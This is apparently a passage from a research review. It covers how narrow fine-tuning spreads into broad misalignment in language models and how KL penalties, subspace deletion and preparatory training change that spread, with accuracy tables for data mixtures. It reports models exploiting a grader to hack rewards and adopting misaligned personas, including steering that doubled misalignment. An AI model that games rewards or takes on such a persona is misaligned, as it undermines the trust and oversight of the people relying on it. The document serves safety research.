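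A sharper test of the persona account would hold behavior fixed under a different prompt, such as the merchant prompt, and measure how well this protects the default. If the default underlies the other personas, holding the merchant fixed should protect the default less than holding the default fixed protects the merchant. If the penalty only supplies counterexamples, the protection should be about equal in both directions.

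### When the behavior disappears from the source too

In reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained under the expert programmer prompt on the coding problems with the exploitable grader. They swapped the two models inside the KL term, computed it on answers the model in training wrote under the default prompt, and gave it a small weight of 0.05. In this form, the penalty falls mainly on answers the original model would rarely give, such as a newly discovered exploit.

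The penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55%, depending on the test prompt, to at most 0.2% under every prompt, including the one used in training. It therefore prevented nearly all reward hacking, whereas in supervised training it had confined the trained behavior to its source context.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the model encounters the behavior. In supervised training, the examples always demonstrate it, but in reinforcement learning the model has to produce the exploit by chance before the reward can strengthen it. A penalty that makes exploits rarer everywhere may keep the model from ever producing one.

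An ordinary KL penalty under the training prompt also eliminated the hacking, but it kept the model from learning most of what it should have. Average accuracy over the four test prompts was 39.5% before training, 44.0% after standard training, 40.3% with the ordinary penalty and 44.2% with the persona-preserving one. This result is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence about the direction of spread.

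Nadaf ran into the same problem when he intervened inside Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful training, he ran the model on identical answers after system prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. He used the differences between the hidden states to find a subspace, a small set of directions that separated the two kinds of speaker. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting the part of its hidden states that lay in this subspace at every step.

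Deleting the subspace cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas deleting a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, and its score for that behavior fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf measured the trained behavior and broad misalignment with the same alignment ratings, so anything that raised alignment everywhere would have lowered both. He couldn't tell whether he had blocked the route by which misalignment spreads or left the model unable to portray a bad character at all.

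His other results suggest at least some link between the subspace and breadth. Adding it to the hidden states of the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers to general questions at rates of up to 45.4%. Deleting it from an already misaligned model removed only about a third of the misalignment. When he left the hidden states alone but stopped the weights from changing along the same directions, the misalignment rate barely changed (26.6% against 26.7%).

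A similar intervention can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a misalignment direction in Qwen2.5 models and pushed the hidden states away from it during training on bad medical advice. Misalignment on general questions rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model, while pushes in random directions didn't raise it. Drake and Eberstadt think the training compensated for the push by moving the model further toward misalignment. But deleting the direction after training roughly halved the rate in the larger model, from 21.4% to 9.8%.

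Drake and Eberstadt also changed how far behavior spread from a context by changing the fine-tuning method while keeping the data the same. When the larger model was trained on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned with LoRA, but only 0.3% were with full fine-tuning. Misalignment from bad medical advice still spread widely under full fine-tuning, to about 22% of answers.

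### Making other contexts harder to change

Ideally, an intervention on receptivity would change the target and leave the source alone. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, where they gave three models harmless training before harmful training. In one version, a model learned to pick its own summary from a pair. Other versions used correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions. Each version used 2,000 examples.

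Training a model to recognize its own writing was the only preparation that never made the model substantially more misaligned later, and it often gave the best protection. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, became more misaligned when it was trained on correct financial advice before risky financial advice than when it was trained on the risky advice alone. Training on the summary task with random labels, which made the model worse at recognizing its own writing, also increased misalignment.

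Earlier training can thus widen or limit later spread, depending on what it teaches. But Tagade and colleagues changed the whole model, so a lower misalignment rate could mean either that its answers to general questions had become harder to shift or that it had learned less from the harmful examples.

### Predicting the effect of dropping a source

The obvious way to test pair-specific effects is to remove one source and measure the effect on one target. Siboni and Rostami did this, and recorded their predictions before training. For each target, they used their estimated effects to choose which of the seven other task types to keep, and predicted how much accuracy would improve over an equal mixture of all seven. They ran each mixture three times. In one of the nine cases the rule kept every source, so there was no prediction to test, which left eight cases.

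| Model and texts | Target | Sources kept | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience | Causal explanations | 4 | 2.64 | −0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience | Multi-hop questions | 4 | 9.92 | 11.89 |
| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience | Critiques | 4 | 3.53 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-24B, neuroscience | Causal explanations | 5 | 3.79 | 2.49 |
| Mistral-24B, neuroscience | Multi-hop questions | 3 | 14.86 | 13.76 |
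| Mistral-24B, neuroscience | Critiques | 6 | 4.95 | 8.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, cancer | Causal explanations | 3 | 1.18 | −0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B, cancer | Multi-hop questions | 5 | 2.68 | 3.10 |

The predictions were off by 2.31 points on average, compared with 6.20 for predicting no change. Predicting the best single value for all eight cases, chosen in hindsight, would have been off by 4.80. Both misses were for causal explanations, where the predicted gains were small and the measured losses were within the range of chance. For the mixtures chosen for the four smaller models, the average error was 2.28 points, compared with 4.64 for predicting no change.

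On Qwen, the chosen mixture raised accuracy on multi-hop questions from 22% to 34%. It left out critiques and both kinds of multiple choice, but dropping critiques alone accounts for about ten of the twelve points, since an earlier run that used every source except critiques scored 32.1%. Dropping critiques also increased the number of examples from each remaining source from about 857 to 1,000, but that increase seems too small to explain much of the gain.

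In an equally clear case, Mistral's mixture for critiques left out only multi-hop questions, and accuracy rose by 8.56 points. Yet Siboni and Rostami kept multi-hop questions in the mixture for causal explanations. No single breadth score would lead to both choices.

These successes are stronger evidence that spread depends on the specific pair of contexts than that it is asymmetric. The largest gains came from separating critiques and multi-hop questions, which interfere with each other in both directions. Definitions were never a target, so the predicted drop in their accuracy after multi-hop training was not tested. That drop would make the two directions opposite in sign, since training on definitions raises accuracy on multi-hop questions.

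The estimated effects were also much worse at predicting how training order changes accuracy. Siboni and Rostami trained models on two sources one after the other, in both orders, and predicted higher accuracy when the more helpful source came last. This held clearly for only one of five pairs of sources. Finishing with definitions rather than critiques raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 8 to 10 points at three model sizes. Finishing with definitions rather than multiple-choice questions with several correct answers lowered accuracy on causal explanations by 5.5 points, the opposite of what they had predicted.
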